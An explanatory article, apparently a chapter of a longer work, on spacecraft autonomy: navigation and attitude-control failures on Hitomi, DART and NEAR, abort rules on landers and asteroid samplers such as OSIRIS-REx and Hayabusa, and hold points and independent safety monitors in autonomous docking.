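The Japanese X-ray observatory Hitomi began to spin out of control on 26 March 2016, after less than six weeks in orbit. According to Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite*, the spacecraft shed large pieces of its solar panels or its extendable telescope.

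The trouble began with a false estimate that the satellite was rotating. Suppose the software estimates a rotation of 20 degrees an hour to the left when the satellite is not rotating at all. To cancel that rotation, the software turns the satellite at 20 degrees an hour to the right. The estimate is now zero, so the software makes no further correction, and nine hours later the satellite faces the opposite way.

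Safe mode should have stopped Hitomi's spin, but it fired the thrusters with settings that did not suit the satellite's configuration, according to Spaceflight101's *Chain of onboard Failures responsible for sending Hitomi Observatory into Deathly Tumble*. The firing sped up the rotation until parts broke off. *Japan Abandons All Hope of Saving Ailing Hitomi Astronomy Satellite* reports that investigators believed controllers had updated a setting after extending an instrument boom, and might have done so incorrectly.

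Updating the safe mode settings was reasonable in itself, because extending a boom changes how a satellite responds to its thrusters. But a spacecraft falls back on safe mode when everything else has failed, so an error in those settings can go unnoticed until nothing is left to correct it.

### Navigation that kept resetting

NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) spacecraft launched on 15 April 2005 to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. It used up its propellant budget less than halfway through the planned 24-hour mission, and it hit MUBLCOM. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains both failures.

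DART's software kept a running estimate of the spacecraft's position and speed, and corrected it with measurements from a GPS receiver. If the estimate and the measurements differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the measurements. But the receiver's speed measurements were always wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so each reset introduced the same error, and the estimate drifted until the next reset. The resets happened about every three minutes throughout the mission.

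A setting called the gain made it worse. It determines how far each measurement corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (measurement − old estimate),

where *K* is the gain. In this simplified example, the software receives a correct position every second but never corrects its speed, which is wrong by 0.6 metres per second. If *K* is 0.1, the position error levels off at about 5 metres. If *K* is 0.01, it grows towards 59 metres. With a reset limit of 50 metres, the higher gain would never cause a reset, while the lower one would cause one about every three minutes.

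DART's team had lowered the gain shortly before launch and, under schedule pressure, did not test the change properly. NASA found that the original gain would have ended the cycle. The team had also not fixed a known bug in the reset software. Its simulations could not reveal the problem because the simulated GPS receiver measured speed perfectly.

DART spent propellant correcting its course for errors that existed only in its estimate. Operators saw how fast it was using fuel but could not intervene, because the spacecraft had no means of receiving commands. Its designers considered this appropriate for a demonstration of autonomy, but it left the mission without one of the basic safeguards on Remote Agent and Earth Observing-1, a way for the ground to take back control.

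The collision also happened because a sensor on DART measured the direction to MUBLCOM accurately but not the distance. The sensor would measure distance only after DART had passed through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind the target. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so it could steer precisely towards MUBLCOM without measuring how far away it was.

DART's collision avoidance activated 83 seconds before impact, but it relied on the same inaccurate navigation data that was guiding the spacecraft. When DART hit the other satellite, it was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, but its navigation software estimated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second. If DART's speed had been steady, it would have been about 125 metres away when collision avoidance activated, which was probably far enough to stop if the system had been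 using the true distance.

Less than four minutes after the collision, DART calculated that it was almost out of propellant and began its retirement manoeuvre. This estimate was wrong too, since about 30% of the propellant remained. Neither satellite broke up, and MUBLCOM returned to operation in a slightly higher orbit.

### An aborted burn that led to more trouble

On 20 December 1998, NASA's NEAR probe began a burn to prepare for entering orbit around the asteroid Eros three weeks later. *Cutting It Fine In Deep Space* (Worth, 1999) reports that the probe aborted the burn because its sensors detected shaking beyond a programmed limit. The shaking was real, but engineers had set the limit too low to allow for the ordinary jolt of the engine starting. NEAR's engine could have continued, whereas Akatsuki later stopped its burn at Venus because of a real engine fault.

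The commands prepared for an abort were incomplete, and after the unnecessary abort NEAR lost contact with Earth and control of its orientation. If it had settled into a stable state instead, the abort might only have caused a delay. The NASA Office of Logic Design reports that the spacecraft fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kg of fuel, equivalent to a change in speed of 96 metres per second. Its solar panels received less light while it was out of control, and the falling voltage eventually switched off the data recorder, erasing data that would have helped investigators.

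Controllers regained contact in time to photograph Eros as NEAR flew past on 23 December. A burn on 3 January put the probe on course back to Eros, where it arrived on 14 February 2000, 13 months late. It still had enough fuel for its original mission, but little or no margin. NEAR survived partly because it had spare time and fuel, whereas a lander a few kilometres above the ground has little of either.

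### Remedies and the harm they can do

The remedies below address different failures, so engineers have to choose them case by case.

| Remedy | Case it suits best | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | DART could have measured its distance from MUBLCOM separately | The sensors disagree and the software uses the wrong one |
| Plausibility checks | Schiaparelli could have rejected an altitude below the ground | The software rejects a surprising but true value, as on Hakuto-R |
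| Longer persistence tests | NEAR could have waited for the engine's starting jolt to pass | A real fault continues for longer |
| Checking the effect of a response | Hitomi could have stopped firing thrusters that were speeding up its spin | The software stops a recovery that needs more time |
| Responses that are safe under several estimates | Schiaparelli could have kept its thrusters on until it confirmed the landing | The response wastes fuel or disturbs a spacecraft that was fine |

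After DART's collision, the investigators recommended that future missions use collision-avoidance sensors completely independent of the main navigation sensors. Separate hardware would not be enough if all the data passed through the same faulty navigation software.

A second source of information also helps only if the software can tell which source is wrong. Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R both detected a disagreement between a distance sensor and an estimate, and on both landers the sensor was right. A third source could have shown that the estimate was wrong. Schiaparelli already had some of the necessary data, including accelerations and the time since entry. Tolker-Nielsen adds that Schiaparelli could have used its radar to work out how far it was tilted, and that a suitable back-up mode might then have landed it softly.

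Plausibility checks are hard to get right. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommended rejecting negative altitudes, which are impossible, and checking for sudden changes in altitude, such as a drop from 3.7 km to a negative value within a second. Hakuto-R had a check for sudden changes, and it caused the crash. A sudden 3 km change is impossible over flat ground but normal at the edge of a deep crater, so the limit has to account for the terrain.

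Software could also reject a doubtful sensor only temporarily. Hakuto-R's software could have started using the rangefinder again if its readings had been steady and had matched the lander's motion for several seconds after the lander crossed the rim. But such readings can also be wrong. The Mars Polar Lander investigators considered whether the radar could have locked onto the heat shield the lander had just dropped, which would have given a smoothly changing distance to the wrong object.

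On Mars Polar Lander, a longer persistence test would have conflicted with the need to stop the engines quickly. To ignore every signal of up to 33 milliseconds, the software would have had to require five touchdown readings in a row. In the worst case, the fifth reading would have come 50 milliseconds after a real touchdown, leaving none of the allowed time for shutting down the engines. Clearing the stored value would have been a better fix because it would not have delayed the response to a real landing.

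A plausibility check could also have saved that lander. At 40 metres up and descending at 13 metres per second, it needed at least about two seconds to reach the ground, so the software could have rejected any touchdown signal before then. But if the radar had overestimated the altitude, the lander might have touched down within those two seconds, and the software would have rejected the real signal and left the engines running.

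Persistence tests can't detect a constant error. DART's speed measurement was wrong throughout the mission, so later readings would have agreed with the earlier ones. Counting the resets would have been more useful, since one every three minutes clearly indicated a navigation problem. After several resets, DART could have stopped its approach or backed away from MUBLCOM. Backing away carries some risk when the distance is unknown, but DART had a good measurement of the direction.

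When software cannot determine which of two estimates is right, it can compare the expected loss from each action. In this invented example, Schiaparelli's software calculates a 90% chance that the lander is on the ground and a 10% chance that it is still high up. Stopping the thrusters loses nothing if the lander is on the ground, but loses the whole mission, worth 100 points, if it is in the air. Keeping them on a little longer loses 5 points if the lander is on the ground, for wasted fuel and the risk of tipping over, and nothing if it is in the air. The expected loss is 10 points for stopping and 4.5 for continuing, so the software should keep the thrusters on while it checks again.

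This calculation requires well-calibrated probabilities, but Schiaparelli's software could not represent uncertainty about the lander's orientation. The calculation also requires an action that is tolerable whichever estimate is correct. Mars Polar Lander may not have had one, because stopping its engines at 40 metres would destroy it and leaving them on for more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown could overturn it.

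## Autonomous aborts in landing and asteroid sampling

Unlike a lander just above Mars, a spacecraft 5 metres above a small asteroid can usually fire its thrusters and leave safely when its readings conflict. Engineers have therefore let software on Mars landers choose where to land, while software on asteroid samplers can also abort the touchdown.

### What an abort needs

The trigger for an abort is a reading or estimate that shows the manoeuvre has become too dangerous. It is useful only if the spacecraft has enough time and fuel to reach a safe state.

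A Mars lander on its parachute cannot return to orbit, the nearest place it could wait. Orbit requires a speed of about 3.5 km per second, but the lander has just lost that much speed in the atmosphere and carries only enough fuel to brake for landing. Hovering would help only briefly, because the engines would have to burn fuel continuously to counter Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s². Time is also short. Schiaparelli fell its last 3.7 km in 34 seconds.

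Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres across that NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft reached in December 2018, has far weaker gravity than Mars. Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues report in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu* that a burn changing the spacecraft's velocity by 0.7 metres per second was enough to escape the asteroid, even after the worst surface contact they considered. A Mars lander would need about five times that change in velocity to hover for one second. After backing away, OSIRIS-REx could also have tried again.

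The Apollo lunar landers could abort a landing because they carried a second stage that could take their crews back to orbit. A robotic lunar lander built for a one-way trip has no such stage, so, much like a Mars lander, it cannot abort by returning to orbit.

### Choosing a landing point on Mars

Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021. Cliffs, rocks and dune fields that would have trapped the rover covered a large part of the landing site, according to *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*. People had identified these hazards from orbital images before launch, or inferred that they were there.

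JPL's *A Neil Armstrong for Mars* describes how two programs used that information during the descent. The Lander Vision System located the spacecraft by matching landmarks in pictures of the ground to a stored map. Safe Target Selection then checked the expected landing point against a stored map of hazards. If the point was too dangerous, the descent stage would fly the rover to the safest point it could reach.

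Suppose the expected landing point carries an 8% risk of losing the rover. A point 200 metres away carries a 1% risk, and one 900 metres away carries a 0.1% risk but is too far to reach with the remaining fuel. The software should choose the 1% point. On an asteroid mission, it might be better for the spacecraft to leave and plan a new approach to the 0.1% point.

A lander can use a hazard map only if it can locate itself on the map. If a safe patch has a radius of 100 metres and the position estimate could be wrong by up to 40 metres, the lander has to aim within 60 metres of the patch's centre. If the estimate could be wrong by up to 150 metres, even aiming at the centre would not guarantee a safe landing.

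The new programs were added to the landing system that Curiosity had used. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System*, a set of slides by the system's lead, Johnson (2021), describes the connection between them as one that "does no harm" and says the rover could still land without the new programs. The new programs could not call off the landing. If they failed, the older system would have landed the rover without being able to choose a landing point or avoid hazards.

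This fallback protects better against a missing position than a wrong one, which could steer the rover from safe ground into a boulder field. Testing was therefore very important. JPL's *Tricky Terrain* shows one of the test vehicles, a small rocket called Xombie that takes off and lands vertically. On Mars, the Lander Vision System found the spacecraft's position.

### Hazards found on the way down

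Orbital images don't show every rock that could tip a lander over. Blue Ghost Mission 1, a robotic lander built by the American company Firefly Aerospace, therefore looked for hazards during its descent to the Moon on 2 March 2025.

Firefly Aerospace's *Spacecraft Autonomy* says the Blue Ghost lander first found its position by comparing camera images with simulated views of the Moon generated on board. Its hazard avoidance software then detected uncharted craters, rocks and slopes, and the lander manoeuvred twice to avoid hazards. The company had chosen a target area 100 metres across, according to FOX Weather's *Firefly's Blue Ghost begins operations on the Moon after upright lunar landing*.

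Blue Ghost's software had more authority than Perseverance's. People had rated the ground at Jezero before the rover arrived and had time to correct their mistakes. Blue Ghost's software had to assess the ground itself, and nobody could review the result before the lander acted on it. collectSPACE (2025) reports that the lander switched off its main engine with 100 seconds left and continued on its small thrusters. It was due to cover the last 10 metres at 1 metre per second, leaving almost no time to correct a bad choice.

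Blue Ghost landed upright, so its choice of landing site was good enough. An orbital photograph in LROC's *Blue Ghost Lunar Lander Seen From Above* shows it on the rim of a crater 12 metres across. The software may have judged that spot safe, or the lander may have come down slightly away from the point it had selected. Firefly's description leaves both possible, because it omits the slopes and rock sizes the software would accept and the distance between the selected and actual landing points.

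### OSIRIS-REx's descent to Bennu

OSIRIS-REx was designed to touch Bennu with a sampler on the end of an arm, stir up the ground with a burst of nitrogen, and leave with at least 60 grams of material. Observations from Earth had suggested large areas of fine grains, so engineers designed the spacecraft to touch down within 25 metres of a chosen point. But boulders covered the asteroid, and the largest hazard-free sites had a radius of 8 metres according to Berry and colleagues, or 4 metres according to *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025).

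The original guidance system used lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Lidar could not directly measure how far the spacecraft had strayed sideways, and its altitude readings would have jumped as the spacecraft passed over large boulders. The team replaced it with Natural Feature Tracking, a camera-based system that engineers had added late in development as a backup because the lidar was behind schedule.

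Norman, Miller and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking*. The spacecraft carried a catalogue of surface features, each with a shape model. During the descent, the software rendered each feature from its model and searched the latest camera image for a match. It used the matches to estimate the spacecraft's position and velocity relative to Bennu.

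The timeline below combines the mission's plan, OSIRIS-REx's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020), with altitudes from Berry and colleagues.

| Time before contact | Altitude | Planned event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h 21 min | In orbit | The spacecraft leaves orbit |
| 2 h 56 min | Descending | The camera starts taking navigation pictures |
| 23 min | Just above 125 m | The software predicts the spacecraft's position and adjusts the next two burns |
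| 22 min | 125 m | The Checkpoint burn sends the spacecraft towards the surface |
| 11 min | 50 m | The Matchpoint burn slows the descent and matches Bennu's rotation |
| 1 min | 5 m | The software decides whether to continue or back away |
| 0 | 0 | The sampler touches the surface at about 10 cm per second |

Until the Checkpoint burn, the spacecraft's path would miss the surface, so it would be safe if it did nothing. After the burn, it would be heading towards the surface and would have to fire its thrusters again to avoid contact. The onboard checks therefore mattered most in the last 22 minutes.

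Berry and colleagues' simulations show why the ground could not simply calculate both burns in advance. By the time the spacecraft reached 125 metres, it could be about 50 metres from its planned position in one direction. Natural Feature Tracking could measure the position to about 2 metres, so the software could correct most of that error. The burns themselves would not be perfect, though, and at the site the team chose, the spacecraft could still land about 8 metres from its target. (These limits should all hold in about 99% of cases.)

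At 5 metres, the software could predict the contact point to within about 1.3 metres. But the spacecraft had made its last course correction, the Matchpoint burn, and was in free fall, so it could only touch the predicted spot or abort. It had about 50 seconds before contact, too little time to consult Earth.

### The rule for waving off

The mission called an abort before contact a "wave-off". In the original design, the spacecraft would wave off only if its predicted contact point was too far from the centre of the site. This protected the spacecraft if it strayed far off course, but a boulder a few metres from the centre would not have triggered a wave-off.

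After seeing Bennu's surface, the team wrote a software patch that compared the predicted contact point with a hazard map made by people on Earth. The mapmakers had to reconsider what counted as a hazard. *Overcoming the Challenges Associated with Image-based Mapping of Small Bodies* (2018) had defined a hazard mainly as an object at least 21 cm across, large enough to block the sampler. The later analysis found that the spacecraft might tip by up to 25 degrees during contact. Even if the sampler landed on good ground, the spacecraft could hit a nearby boulder while tipping or backing away.

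The software did not treat the predicted contact point as exact. It spread the probability of contact over the surrounding ground and added up the part that fell on hazards:

*P*(unsafe contact) = the sum, over all hazardous patches, of the chance of touching each patch.

If this was above a threshold, the spacecraft would back away.

In this simplified example, the threshold is 5% and the hazardous ground begins at a straight line. The 1.3-metre limit corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.42 metres.

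| Predicted contact point | Standard deviation | Chance of unsafe contact | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m from the line | 0.42 m | About 1% | Continue |
| 0.5 m from the line | 0.42 m | About 12% | Wave off |
| 1 m from the line | 0.85 m | About 12% | Wave off |

In the last row, the predicted point is as far from the hazard as in the first, but the estimate is less certain.

The rule also lets the spacecraft accept some hazards. With the smaller standard deviation, a hazardous patch 10 cm square directly under the predicted point would add only about 0.9% to the risk. Berry and colleagues' maps include real hazards too small to trigger a wave-off.

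The mission allowed at most a 1% chance of unsafe contact. For extra margin, the team chose the threshold in its simulations so that the risk across all possible contact points came to 0.5%. A lower threshold would have prevented more unsafe contacts but caused more wave-offs. Berry and colleagues define the chance of success as

*P*(success) = 1 − *P*(wave-off) − *P*(unsafe contact).

Burns and Lauretta estimated a chance of just under 8% that the spacecraft would wave off at Nightingale, the chosen site. With a 0.5% chance of unsafe contact, the chance of a safe touchdown would be about 91.5%. These calculations covered tipping and backing away, but did not yet include rocks that might damage the sampler.

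The wave-off rule let the team consider sites smaller than the area where the spacecraft might land. Without it, the team would have had to accept more risk to the spacecraft, because Bennu had no large, clear site.

The rule also affected the choice between the last two sites. A wave-off was about ten times less likely at Osprey, but Nightingale had more of the fine material the sampler could collect. Most of the mission's planning board preferred Nightingale because the first touchdown there was more likely to collect enough material. A minority thought any touchdown would probably collect enough, and preferred Osprey for its lower risk of a wave-off. The lead scientist, Lauretta, and the project manager, Burns, both chose Nightingale, and a senior NASA official agreed.

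That was a reasonable choice because a wave-off would have set the mission back much less than a poor sample. The spacecraft could have tried again after a wave-off. A touchdown would probably have disturbed the features it used for navigation and forced it to move to the backup site. The team also could not be sure of measuring a small sample accurately.

### What happened on 20 October 2020

The team rehearsed the descent twice before the real attempt, going further each time. According to *Alternative Sample Mass Measurement Technique for OSIRIS-REX Sample Collection Phase* (2021), the rehearsals ended in planned wave-offs at different stages. The team had therefore tested backing the spacecraft away before its safety depended on that manoeuvre.

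The software did not wave off OSIRIS-REx's sampling attempt. Norman and colleagues report that the spacecraft touched down within 1 metre of its target, and within 3.5 cm and 1.4 seconds of the predicted place and time. Engineers confirmed that the thrusters fired shortly after contact, according to the University of Arizona's *OSIRIS-REx Successfully Touches Asteroid Bennu in Sample Grab*. This back-away burn was planned whether or not the spacecraft touched the surface, so a wave-off only meant starting it early. That made the abort simpler and easier to trust than a manoeuvre used only in emergencies.

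The spacecraft brought back 121.6 grams, about twice the requirement. The flight is strong evidence that the navigation worked but only partial evidence about the wave-off rule, because the rule was applied to a good approach and the rehearsals tested the escape without a real hazard to trigger it. The 3.5 cm error also suggests that the 1.3-metre limit was very cautious, although one landing can't establish that. A limit that cautious would mostly have caused unnecessary wave-offs.

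### How Hayabusa came to rest on Itokawa

Fifteen years earlier, Japan's Hayabusa had tried to abort a descent to the asteroid Itokawa and landed instead. JAXA's *Hayabusa Landed on and Took Off from Itokawa successfully* (2005) reconstructs what happened from data recorded on board.

At 5:40 am Japanese time on 20 November 2005, Hayabusa began to fall freely from 17 metres up. A sensor looked for obstacles beneath its solar panels, each about 4.2 by 1.4 metres. If it found one, the spacecraft was supposed to fire its thrusters and climb away. The panels powered the ion engine that Hayabusa needed to return to Earth, according to a description quoted by Lakdawalla (2005).

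The sensor detected something, and the software tried to start the ascent. But another rule allowed the ascent burn only if the spacecraft's orientation was within certain limits. It was outside them, so the software continued the descent. The rule was sensible because thrusters push a tilted spacecraft partly sideways. At a tilt of 60 degrees, only half of the thrust acts upwards.

Hayabusa bounced gently twice and stayed on the surface for about half an hour. It did not collect a sample in the planned way, because the software had not activated the sensor that would have detected the touchdown and triggered the sampler. Short thruster pulses kept correcting its attitude but were too weak to lift it off.

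Controllers did not realise Hayabusa had landed because it had stopped sending detailed data, as planned, and the landing happened while ground stations were changing over. Spaceflight Now initially reported that the probe had probably stalled less than 30 feet (9 metres) above the surface. Controllers ordered it to leave at 6:58 am because they thought it had drifted away from the landing site. The command got Hayabusa off the asteroid, but the probe then went into safe mode and took two days to recover.

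Either rule would have been reasonable by itself, but together they let the software trigger an abort that it was not allowed to carry out. Engineers have to check that a spacecraft can escape in every condition in which an abort might be triggered. OSIRIS-REx met this requirement better because its designers made the escape burn strong enough for the worst contacts they considered. Hayabusa survived the mistake largely because Itokawa's gravity is so weak. JAXA found no serious damage from the half hour on the surface, although one heat sensor needed checking.

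Controllers on Earth had aborted an earlier Hayabusa descent on 4 November. JAXA reported that they sent the command after the spacecraft's navigation computer, about 700 metres up, detected information that did not meet the requirements. At that height a slow-moving spacecraft could wait for a command from Earth, but not in the last few metres.

### Removing a safeguard for the second attempt

For the next attempt, on 26 November, the team stopped obstacle readings from triggering an abort. Matogawa (2005), in *The Longest Day of "HAYABUSA"*, explains that the sensor had helped cause aborts in rehearsals even at its lowest range setting. The team kept only three reasons to abort:

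- the laser altimeter lost sight of Itokawa
- two of the four beams that measured distance near the surface failed
- the spacecraft tilted by more than 60 degrees relative to the ground

The sensor detected an obstacle again, but this time the descent continued. Hayabusa touched the surface at 10 cm per second and left about a second later. Matogawa wrote within days that the sampler had fired, but project manager Junichiro Kawaguchi was still waiting for confirmation. The episode is therefore better evidence that removing the abort trigger allowed a touchdown than that the sampling system worked.

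Hayabusa's sensor-triggered abort was there to protect the solar panels, unlike the constraints that engineers removed on Earth Observing-1, which had protected nothing. Removing it risked the spacecraft's return to Earth, but was defensible because the sensor had repeatedly stopped the mission from achieving its purpose and Hayabusa had already survived an unplanned stay on the surface.

Its successor, Hayabusa2, aborted a rehearsal at the asteroid Ryugu in September 2018. About 600 metres up, its laser altimeter could not reliably measure the distance to the very dark surface, so the spacecraft climbed away by itself. The team was able to keep this safeguard by adjusting the altimeter's settings, and the spacecraft got much closer on later descents.

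China's Tianwen-2 may provide the next comparison. On 6 July, *China's Tianwen-2 probe reaches target asteroid, starts scientific exploration* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the spacecraft was 20 km from asteroid 2016 HO3 and would survey it in detail before sampling. Two days later, *Secretive Chinese probe snaps first photo of Earth's mysterious 'quasi-moon'* (Baker, 2026) reported that the first close-up image suggested sampling might be harder than planned. News reports up to early October mentioned no sampling attempt, so there are no flight results yet on Tianwen-2's abort rules.

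### Who set the limits and who applied them

| Descent | What people set | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Perseverance | Hazard ratings for the landing site | Found its position and could divert to the safest reachable point |
| Blue Ghost | The target area | Detected hazards and manoeuvred around them |
| OSIRIS-REx | The hazard map and the acceptable risk | Calculated the risk at the predicted contact point and continued |
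| Hayabusa, 20 November | The obstacle trigger and the orientation limits for ascent | Called for an abort, then blocked it |
| Hayabusa, 26 November | Three remaining reasons to abort | Continued despite an obstacle reading |
| Hayabusa2 rehearsal | The altimeter settings and the rule for aborting | Climbed away when the altimeter readings became unreliable |

Blue Ghost's software had the most freedom in judging the ground, though engineers presumably set its limits for slopes and rocks. On the asteroid missions, people could revise the limits between attempts, and Hayabusa's team did so in six days.

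OSIRIS-REx's authority to refuse a touchdown was also an exception to how the mission normally worked. *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG*, by Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues, counts more than 130 manoeuvres at Bennu and describes the spacecraft's onboard autonomy as limited. For most of its time there, the navigation team on Earth regularly updated the spacecraft's predicted path and upcoming burns. The software received authority over the touchdown because the decision depended on measurements that would not exist until the last minute.

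## Holds, approvals and aborts in autonomous docking

A spacecraft approaching a docking target can usually back away and try again, as OSIRIS-REx could at Bennu. But a collision in orbit endangers two spacecraft, and one of them may have people on board. Designers therefore divide the approach into stages with stopping points between them. On some missions, the software has needed approval from ground controllers to move closer but could retreat without it.

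### The geometry of an approach

A hold point is a place, fixed relative to the target, where the spacecraft waits until conditions are right for the next stage. SpaceX's Dragon cargo ship, for example, approached the International Space Station from below and paused at several hold points. The last stop was a "capture box" about 10 metres away, where an astronaut caught the ship with a robotic arm, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX waves off space station cargo delivery for a day* (2017).

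Between hold points, the spacecraft must stay inside an approach corridor. ESA's *Final approach of ATV towards ISS takes place in a predefined rendezvous* (2006) shows the corridor for Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a cargo ship, as a funnel that narrows towards the station, with a preset closing speed. The narrowing makes sense because a spacecraft 5 metres off course has plenty of time to correct the error from 200 metres away, but very little from 10 metres.

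Speed limits also tighten as the spacecraft nears its target. One rule would cap the speed, in metres per second, at 1/200 of the distance in metres. That allows 1 metre per second at 200 metres and 0.1 at 20 metres, and always leaves at least 200 seconds before contact at the current speed. A spacecraft that followed this rule for the whole approach would never arrive, so the limit has to stop falling near the target.

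In an example with assumed values, a spacecraft closes at 0.1 metres per second, and an order from the ground takes effect 60 seconds after a problem begins. The radio signal takes less than a second of that, even through a relay satellite. People spend the rest noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

| Situation | Time until contact | When the ground's order takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m away, steady speed | 200 s | 140 s before contact |
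| 5 m away, steady speed | 50 s | 10 s after contact |
| 20 m away, thruster stuck on | 40 s | 20 s after contact |

In the last row, the thruster pushes the spacecraft towards the target with an acceleration of 0.02 m/s². The time *t* comes from

distance = *vt* + ½*at*²,

and 0.1 × 40 + ½ × 0.02 × 40² is 20 metres. The spacecraft would hit at 0.9 metres per second, nine times its intended speed. An onboard monitor that reacted within two seconds would act before the spacecraft had moved 25 cm.

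Retreating is harder than it sounds because both spacecraft are in orbit. Suppose a cargo ship is waiting 20 metres behind a station that circles the Earth every 92 minutes. It brakes by 0.1 metres per second to back away, and then its thrusters fail. The ship drops back at first, but braking has also put it into a slightly lower, faster orbit, so it then catches up. By the standard equations for relative motion, it passes about 140 metres beneath the station 20 minutes later and is about 1.6 km ahead after one orbit. If it pushed itself straight down at the same speed instead, it would return after one orbit to its starting point, 20 metres from the station, and a small error could then cause a collision.

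Engineers call a path passively safe if the spacecraft will stay clear of the target without firing its thrusters again. *Flight Dynamics and GN&C for Spacecraft Servicing Missions*, by Naasz, Zimpfer and colleagues, describes how NASA planned to use such a path on a robotic mission to the Hubble Space Telescope that the agency studied after the 2003 Columbia disaster. The servicing craft would first have entered a "safety ellipse" near Hubble, giving it time to work out the telescope's orientation if Hubble was tumbling out of control. It would then have needed "authority to proceed" before each further stage, including at a hold point 10 metres away.

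### The ATV's independent monitor

The ATV weighed 20.7 tonnes, and its designers had to keep the station safe even after two failures on board. Three identical computers flew the approach and checked one another. This protected against a broken computer, but all three ran the same software, so a programming mistake could have affected them all at once.

ESA therefore added a separate Monitoring and Safing Unit. According to ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006), this unit continuously compared the ATV's position and the main computers' performance with stored limits. If it detected a critical failure or a dangerous approach, it would cut off the main system and perform a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. It would then point the ATV at the Sun to keep the solar panels lit, and leave it in a minimal "survival" mode.

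Jean-François Clervoy, an astronaut who advised the programme, compared the unit to a satellite inside a satellite. It had its own computers, software, batteries, thrusters and sensors for tracking the approach, and shared only the propellant with the rest of the ATV. DART's collision avoidance had lacked this independence.

The monitor's software was also small, at about 15,000 lines of code out of roughly a million on the whole vehicle. It could be small because it only had to detect that the approach had become unsafe and perform one escape, whereas the main computers had to fly the entire mission and recover from faults. ESA's software manager, Klaus Ludwig, said the team had deliberately kept it small so that they could test it more thoroughly. It ran in fixed cycles of 100 milliseconds, which made its behaviour fully predictable for a given set of inputs. A Danish company, Rovsing,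 tested it independently, including with tests designed solely to make it fail.

ESA claimed that testing had reproduced all the conditions the software might face. That can't be literally true when sensor readings vary continuously, but engineers can get much closer to testing every condition with a program that has one response than with a planner.

The monitor was the last resort. In a milder emergency, the ATV's ordinary autopilot could stop, back up or drift away before trying again, according to ESA's *Jules Verne*, an article about the first ATV's flight plan. The station's crew and the control centre in Toulouse could also order a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. A Russian radar system called Kurs helped the crew judge the approach by providing distance and speed measurements independent of the ATV's satellite navigation, according to ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates key capabilities*.

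Giving several parties the power to order a retreat makes unnecessary retreats more likely. This was a reasonable risk, since the ATV could usually return for another attempt, whereas a missed warning could have been fatal.

The first ATV, Jules Verne, launched in March 2008 and had to demonstrate its collision avoidance manoeuvre before it could approach the station. It did the test on 14 March from more than 10,000 miles (16,000 km) behind the station, so it moved away from an imaginary point in space. Spaceflight Now reports that engineers in Toulouse sent a "red button" command, which made the ATV shut down its normal control system and hand over to the monitor. ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008) confirmed that the manoeuvre had worked.

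Spaceflight Now says the monitor is a computer with no backup, while ESA says it contains two identical computers, one ready to replace the other. Both may be right, because the second computer disabled itself once the first had started the manoeuvre.

The test was good evidence that the ATV could escape, but people on the ground triggered the escape, so the monitor did not have to detect a dangerous approach by itself. It did not have to during the actual docking in April either, because Jules Verne docked without needing any escape manoeuvres. Confidence that the monitor could detect danger therefore rested mainly on ground tests.

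### Fewer approvals on Orbital Express

In 2007 the US military research agency DARPA flew a $300 million mission called Orbital Express to test refuelling and repairing satellites in orbit. ASTRO, a servicing spacecraft built by Boeing, practised on NextSat, a smaller satellite that could not manoeuvre. *Orbital Express Program Summary* (Leinz, 2012) gives their masses as about 1,100 kg and 224 kg.

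Boeing numbered the mission's levels of autonomy, which differed in how often the software had to stop for authority to proceed. At the lowest levels, the ground gave several approvals during an operation so that the team could watch each step closely. Later operations needed fewer, and the highest level needed none, according to a Boeing release in Defense Industry Daily's *Orbital Express*. The first free flight took place at Level 4, at which controllers simply watched. (This numbering is unrelated to Baker and Phillips' later scale.)

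| Operation | The ground's part |
|---|---|
| Early transfers of fuel and a battery, with the spacecraft joined | Several approvals |
| 5 May: ASTRO backs away to 10 m and recaptures NextSat | No approvals |
| 16 June: ASTRO flies around NextSat and recaptures it | No approvals |
| Late June: ASTRO returns from 7 km and catches NextSat with its arm | A brief intervention to align the docking ports |

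The team had therefore practised with approvals mostly while the two spacecraft were joined and could not collide. By the first separation on 5 May, the team was willing to fly without them. Boeing (2007) described that flight as the first rendezvous and capture in orbit without any control from the ground or exchange of navigation data between the two spacecraft.

Removing the approvals made practical sense because ASTRO was out of contact with the ground for most of the 5 May flight, Spaceflight Now reports, and stopping for permission could have meant long waits close to NextSat. SpaceRef's *Orbital Express Status 17 June 2007* (2007) explains that, even without approvals, ASTRO would abort automatically if its sensors or navigation went outside their limits.

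### The failure at 10 metres

On the evening of 11 May, during the second free flight, ASTRO was holding position 10 metres from NextSat when one of its computers failed. The computer processed data from the cameras and laser rangefinder that ASTRO used to locate NextSat, and without it ASTRO could no longer navigate safely at such close range.

According to a DARPA statement, onboard fault protection reacted immediately and sent ASTRO to a hold point 120 metres away (Cowing, 2007, *DARPA's Orbital Express Encounters Serious Sensor Flight Computer Anomaly*). DARPA spokesperson Jan Walker said the software's first priority was to avoid hitting NextSat (Clark, 2007, *Computer problem interrupts satellite servicing demo*).

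Requiring ground approval would not have prevented this emergency, because ASTRO was already waiting at a hold point. Controllers can withhold approval to stop a spacecraft with a known problem from moving closer. But holding position 10 metres from another satellite takes working sensors and regular thruster firings, so the hold itself becomes dangerous if either fails.

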